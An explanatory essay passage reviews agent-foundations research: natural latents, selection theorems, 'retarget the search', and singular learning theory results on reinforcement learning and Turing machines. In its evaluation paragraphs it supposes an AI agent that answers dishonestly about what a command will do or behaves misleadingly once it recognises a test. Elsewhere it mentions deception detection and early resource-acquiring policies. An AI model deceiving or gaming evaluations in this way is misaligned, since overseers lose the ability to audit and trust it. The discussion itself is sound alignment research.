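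Later in 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. They hoped eventually to build a simulator that could automatically select which summaries of a fluid to keep, which engineers now do by hand. The work had produced nothing notable by the end of the year. They estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Wentworth thought this was plausible, especially with regular feedback from experiments, because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

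The theorems about world models also suggest that an evaluator could use Richens and colleagues' procedure to work out what an agent expects its actions to do, then look for dangerous mistakes. Their demonstration is far from such an audit, because it used a small environment with at most 500 probabilities to recover, while a coding agent working on a real computer faces too many states to list.

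The evaluator could more simply ask the agent what a command will do and then run the command in a safe copy of the system. A dishonest agent could give a false answer. Inferring its expectations from its choices might then help, but an agent that recognized the test could make misleading choices too. Evaluators would have to try both methods on the same agents to find out whether the theorem adds anything.

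### Staff and money

Few people work on natural abstractions. Wentworth described his own work in 2024 as that of two people, and Shallow Review's page on natural abstractions estimates one to ten full-time-equivalent researchers for the whole field. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates 10 to 50 for that field, including some who don't use singular learning theory. Neither estimate is dated, but both pages list work from 2025. The researchers who prove selection theorems are harder to count because the recent results come from separate groups, including one at Google DeepMind.

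Developmental interpretability has also attracted far more money than it had two years ago, though it now shares that money with other research. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants to Timaeus totalling $1,557,000, awarded in January 2025 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit whose founders include Murfet, Hoogland and several researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that in July Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, committed $160 million to Resolution, about a hundred times the earlier sum. By late summer Resolution had nearly 30 staff.

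Some agent foundations researchers have also joined Resolution. Money and staff make a serious test of these ideas more likely, but they are only evidence of what a funder expects.

### Steam engines and the time available

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) defends this kind of research with a comparison from the Industrial Revolution, when engineers improved steam engines by trial and error, without understanding heat. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Decades later, thermodynamics explained why hotter engines at higher pressure were more efficient, and further theory helped engineers understand when machines would suddenly break.

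Hoogland compares the guardrails on today's AI systems to safety valves, and tests for dangerous abilities to pressure tests. He expects such tests alone will not be enough in the long run. He also argues that alignment techniques in practice are ordinary training methods applied to different data. In his view, a theory of how data shapes a network would therefore let developers design its abilities and values, much as materials scientists design a substance. Patterning is an early attempt to do this.

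The comparison is fair in that basic science often has no obvious use at first. But the committee did not need thermodynamics to recommend safety valves, and by Hoogland's own account the theory took two to five decades to arrive. Tom Reed, a podcast host who interviewed Geoffrey Irving in June 2026, reports that Irving, one of Resolution's founders, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in roughly two to three years. If Irving is right, a theory that matures as slowly as thermodynamics did will come too late to guide the design of those systems.

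Theorists can answer that AI systems will soon do much of the research themselves and compress decades of work into a few years. At the end of 2024, Wentworth thought that if AI systems were only two or three years from improving themselves, people would probably have to hand much of alignment research over to them, and people's own understanding of the problem would then be the main limit on progress. On that view, theory is useful even if little time is left, because somebody has to pose the right questions and recognize a bad answer.

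Automation could also shorten the race. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the researchers who joined worry about automation research that might make AI more capable in general. Their best guess is that Resolution will avoid such research and only make good use of existing AI systems. The defence of slow science now depends heavily on whether those systems can speed up theory more than AI development, which is uncertain.

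## Do the programs still explain agency, and did testing cost them clarity?

None of the three programs has yet explained what makes a system an agent. The theorems on world models establish what a capable agent must know, but not how it represents or pursues a goal. The natural abstraction program offers a plan for changing an AI system's goal, provided the system has one that people can find. Singular learning theory did not involve goals until researchers extended it to reinforcement learning. The agent foundations researchers who joined Resolution want to know what goals and agents are, but most experiments based on the theory concern networks that complete names or match brackets. Testing is responsible for little of this failure to explain agency. It blurred one important term, but the theorists' plainest mistake came from trying too few examples.

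### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like parts?

If a system reliably gets what it seems to want in many different situations, must it contain a goal, a model of the world, and a process that uses the model to choose actions? Wentworth calls this the agent-like structure problem. An auditor needs the answer because she can inspect a system's goal only if the system stores one.

The standard counterexample is the lookup table, which can also satisfy the theorems on world models. If a robot receives one of ten possible observations at each step and acts for 20 steps, a table listing the right move after every possible history would need about 10²⁰ rows. A robot following this table would behave exactly like a planner without storing a goal anywhere.

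In early 2024 Alex Altair led a small team at AI Safety Camp that tried to state the problem precisely enough to prove something. Their formalization has a class of environments, a set of policies, a score for how well each policy performs across the environments, and a measure of how agent-like its structure is. They hoped to prove that any policy with a high enough score and a short enough description must have a nearly agent-like structure. The limit on length rules out the lookup table. The team did not prove this, and even defining the measure of structure is hard.

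A limit on length also allows some short programs that do not look like agents. A robot that keeps its left hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outside, without a map or any representation of the exit. This rule can fail in mazes with detached walls, but slightly longer rules can solve those. To rule out such programs, a theorem would need a class of environments so varied that no collection of tricks is shorter than a planner, and nobody knows whether the real world is that varied.

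Another reply to the counterexample is that working out the table's 10²⁰ correct moves takes planning, so an agent must have helped produce the table, even if the table doesn't contain one. This doesn't help an auditor much, because she has only the finished system to examine. Also, a neural network's weights are set by gradient descent, which doesn't plan or have a model of the environment.

The theorems on world models are the clearest progress since then, but they cover only one of an agent's supposed parts.

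### Redirecting an AI system's goal

Wentworth's main plan for alignment, "retarget the search", depends on a favourable answer. As he describes it in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), researchers would first learn enough about abstraction to read an AI system's internal concepts reliably. They would then choose a good target from those concepts and write it into whatever part of the system directs its planning. The system would keep its abilities and use them for the new goal.

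Researchers can already make edits that look similar. With ROME, for example, they find a simple pattern in a network's weights that seems to correspond to a concept or relation, and change it. Wentworth thinks such edits are unreliable because researchers decide in advance what the units of meaning are, such as single neurons or directions in the activations, and these units turn out to mix several meanings. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", meaning that the network and its environment determine the natural units, and researchers have to discover them. He hopes the theory of abstraction will show how.

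The translation between human and machine concepts would not have to be perfect. Let u(x) be how good outcome x really is, and v(x) the score that researchers write into the system. If the two never differ by more than ε, the outcome x_v that scores highest on v is nearly as good as the best outcome, x_u:

u(x_v) ≥ v(x_v) − ε ≥ v(x_u) − ε ≥ u(x_u) − 2ε.

If v is off by at most one point on a 100-point scale for every outcome, choosing by v loses at most two points. But if v is badly wrong about even one outcome that the system can reach, a strong planner may choose that outcome. High average agreement between a network's concepts and ours, which most comparisons of representations measure, therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss.

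Wentworth also thinks that researchers need a theory of abstraction to say what an agent is. He would like a test for finding anything in a detailed physical simulation that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does. The copies would never match atom for atom, so the test needs a definition of "the same thing". He guesses that this definition is about 80 percent of the problem.

The strongest objection to retargeting is that a mind's values may not be in one place. One critic of Wentworth's 2025 plan asked what it would take to retarget a person to devote his life to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and then to do things he would normally find abhorrent. With a century of neuroscience, the critic thought, someone might make him work on the problem for ten minutes. After that, his habits, principles, friendships and understanding of what things are for would shape his behavior again. The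 critic expected an advanced AI's values to be just as diffuse and not cleanly separated from its understanding.

Another researcher replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, and that these plans are not much worse than their real ones. A general planner also has to break problems into smaller ones and work on each in turn, so it must be able to redirect its planning constantly. Someone who could edit that process might be able to exploit it.

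The reply is convincing about planning but less so about values. A crime novelist can plan a murder without becoming a murderer, because her own values still determine what she does with the plan. Retargeting has to change those values too, or keep them from ever interfering. After some hours of thought, the critic became more optimistic about redirecting a mind towards a well-defined research problem, though with perhaps nine tenths of its effort lost, but still doubted that an edit would last as the mind kept developing.

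Others have questioned whether AI systems will contain a general search, since rules of thumb take less computation. Wentworth's defenders answer that the search he means would use rules of thumb to narrow the options instead of trying them all, so it could be efficient. Users already redirect language models by changing the prompt. If that kept working for far more capable systems, alignment would be easy and nobody would need to edit anything. The editing plan is for systems that have aims of their own and only appear to follow the prompt.

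### A learning theory for agents

Developmental interpretability came to agents through the work on reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, from January 2026, which puts a policy's regret in place of the loss in Watanabe's formula. If one policy has higher regret than another by δG, but a learning coefficient lower by δλ, the idealized learner prefers the simpler policy until the number of attempts n satisfies

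n / log n = δλ / δG.

In the cheese experiment, the 11-by-11 grid allowed only 14,520 combinations of positions for the agent and the cheese, so the experimenters could calculate the regret exactly. The agent received a reward of γ^(T−1) for reaching the cheese in T steps, where γ is slightly below one, so shorter paths earned a larger reward. Across 25 networks, the estimated LLC averaged 28 while the agent wandered up and left, 126 while it headed for the top-left corner, and 329 once it went straight to the cheese.

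By these figures, a wrong goal might last longer if it adds less regret during training. If heading for the corner had a regret of 0.05, the idealized learner would prefer it for about 43,000 attempts, ignoring constant terms. If the regret were only 0.01, the learner would prefer it for about 250,000.

The experimenters draw a broader lesson for alignment. On this theory, an agent may start out doing something quite different from what it does later, and stick with it because it is simpler. People tend to assume instead that early behaviour is a rough version of later behaviour. The experimenters suggest that acquiring resources could be one such early behaviour, because it helps in many environments and a single policy of acquiring resources might be simpler than a separate policy for each. That is a guess about which policy has the lower learning coefficient, and they did not test it.

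The corner-seeking stage also depended on ordinary training settings. With γ at 0.99 and the cheese placed at random in at least 60 percent of episodes, the agents went directly from wandering to seeking the cheese. The LLC averages come from settings the experimenters chose because most runs there showed both transitions, so the averages do not measure how common such stages are. The theorem also requires that no attempt earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This holds on a grid where the result of every move is predictable, but it fails wherever an agent can get lucky, as in poker.

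The theory also doesn't define a goal. "Heading for the corner" is an observer's description of what the agent does. The network might represent the corner as a destination, or it might just move up and left until it hits a wall.

### How a program's structure affects the loss

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) studied whether learning distinguishes between systems that, like these two networks, behave alike but work differently. They used Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that mathematicians use to define computation. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine by reading its code from a tape. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread each entry of the code with some small probability. These probabilities are continuous, so programs become points in a landscape like a neural network's, and each correct program has a learning coefficient.

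For example, suppose one program gives the wrong answer if the machine misreads any of three entries. If the chances of misreading them are w₁, w₂ and w₃, the loss is roughly (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)², and λ is 3/2. A second program stores the same information in all three entries and takes a majority vote, so it fails only if the machine misreads at least two. Its loss is roughly (w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃)², and λ is 3/4. Both programs always give the right answer when the machine makes no errors, but with 10,000 examples, a Bayesian learner would favour the second by about 1,000 to 1, ignoring constant factors. Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian learning can choose between algorithms, not just between the functions they compute.

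They also derived a formula for the curvature of the loss. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which misreading entry i once would change the answer to input x. Then

½ ∂²H / ∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = E[gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x)],

where H is the loss and E is the average over inputs.

This result applies to the lookup table, where each row matters for only one input. That makes gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) zero for any two different rows, so every row adds ½ to λ. If each row can go wrong in one way, a table with 1,000 rows has a λ of 500. A program with 60 such entries that gives the same answers has a λ of at most 30. With enough data, a Bayesian learner would therefore reject the table even without a limit on length. However, it would prefer any compact program to the table, including one like the left-hand rule for mazes. To connect the result to agency, someone would have to show that planners have lower learning coefficients than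 the alternatives.

In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers can detect a program's structure from its susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a system respond to small changes in the data. They used simple machines that read a string of up to three symbols, either As and Bs or 0s and 1s, and accept it if it contains an A or a 0. Each machine has a starting state, two intermediate states, and final states for accepting and rejecting. There are about 30 billion such machines, and 19 million of them answer correctly on all 28 strings. Many of these differ only in instructions they never use, and ignoring those differences leaves 38,019 machines.

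In some of the machines, no intermediate state handles both strings the machine will accept and strings it will reject. Snikkers and colleagues proved that this constrains the table of susceptibilities, which has a row for each string and a column for each instruction. In the block formed by the rows for accepted strings and the columns for instructions that only rejected strings use, the rows must all be combinations of at most two patterns. The same holds for the rows for rejected strings and the columns for instructions that only accepted strings use.

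They then estimated the table for all 38,019 machines. Every machine that keeps the strings apart passed the test, as the theorem requires, and all the others failed, which Snikkers and colleagues had not proved. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the failures, because in the blocks that broke the limit, the third pattern was typically about half as strong as the first. The difference also showed up without the test. The main way in which the tables vary was correlated with how much a machine mixes the two kinds of string, and the correlation had an absolute value of 0.97.

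A second theorem concerns symmetry. If a machine treats A exactly like 0 and B exactly like 1, for example, its susceptibilities must show the same symmetry. Across five example machines, the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1 was at most 0.04 for symmetries a machine had and at least 0.19 for those it lacked.

Anyone could have read these structures off a machine's instructions, so the method is not yet useful here. But the results support the link between structure and geometry better than the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B did, because the researchers knew the right answer for every machine. The machines have no goals, so a comparable test of agency would instead take small programs that solve the same mazes, some by planning and some by habit, and check whether their susceptibilities differ.

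### Did experiments dilute the theory?

In December 2024 Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers choose problems on which they can show progress and avoid the ones that matter most, like a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. If he is right, researchers who have to produce experiments from a theory will drift towards whatever is easy to measure.

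The history of developmental interpretability partly supports him. In 2023 Hoogland and colleagues hoped to detect deception, and ideally to intervene before a network formed misaligned values. The program's most practical result so far is a method for reducing a reward model's preference for long answers, which a public benchmark measures. The pressure to work at scale also made the program's central term less clear, because researchers now use "LLC" for the output of a sampler that may move far from the trained network. Yet an experiment by Ji and colleagues exposed this problem. Murfet and his collaborators also kept proving theorems about Turing machines, though no developer had asked for them.

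One reader of Wentworth's essay replied that theorists are also prone to the streetlight effect, since they can always find a toy model that is elegant and tractable because it leaves out the details on which success depends. Wentworth had praised physicists for seeing ways into the hard problems. The reader answered that physicists can usually learn from experiments when they are wrong, and cited string theory as an example of what can happen when they can't.

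Another complaint is that the theory was oversold before anyone tested it. A reviewer who had worked toward the same goals at MIRI spent many hours questioning Wentworth about his work and was unimpressed. His clearest example concerns the committees with vetoes from the selection theorems program. Wentworth had claimed that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market will pass up a certain gain.

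Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice vetoes it, and Bob then vetoes a second deal with the roles reversed. Accepting both would have left each of them $2 richer. The reviewer pointed out that two capable people would not let this happen. Bob could pay Alice $2 to accept the first deal, or they could agree in advance to accept any deal that raises their total wealth. They would then act much more like a single agent. By the reviewer's account, Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation.

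This mistake persisted because nobody had reduced a sweeping claim to a case with two people and two offers, and experiments on networks had nothing to do with it. A habit of testing claims on small cases would have made the theory clearer. The reviewer also found that one of Wentworth's theorems about abstraction applied only to an infinite number of variables, and objected that there are only finitely many windows in the world. Wentworth and Lorell later proved theorems that do cover finite cases, using better mathematics rather than experiments.

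Some readers of the 2025 plan made a broader version of the complaint. One accused Wentworth of jumping from a few particulars to the most general axioms without any intermediate steps, an error Francis Bacon saw in Aristotle's followers. Another thought that asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy. Natural latents work well for gases but have trouble with dogs and cats, which suggests that these readers have a point, though a theory that covers only some concepts could still be worth having.

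Vanessa Kosoy takes the most favourable view of combining theory with experiment. Her review of Hoogland and colleagues' agenda praised it as one of the few that keep a strong balance between the two, and she thought it might become a bridge between theorists and experimenters elsewhere. The history of susceptibilities supports her view. Physicists had long used the idea, and interpretability researchers adapted it to measure neural networks. Snikkers and colleagues then applied it to Turing machines, which led to two new theorems and a pattern in 38,019 machines that still needs a general proof.

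Kosoy also identified two gaps that experiments have not filled. Researchers lack a theory of what makes architectures such as the transformer special among singular models, and of how gradient descent relates to Bayesian learning, which would take an impossible amount of computation. She suggested replacing the Bayesian learner with a practical algorithm that approaches the same answer over time, then looking for a feature of the landscape that determines how long this takes. If researchers filled both gaps, she wrote, singular learning theory would become "straightforwardly the theory for understanding deep learning". The work on reinforcement learning still lists the relation to gradient descent as an open problem.
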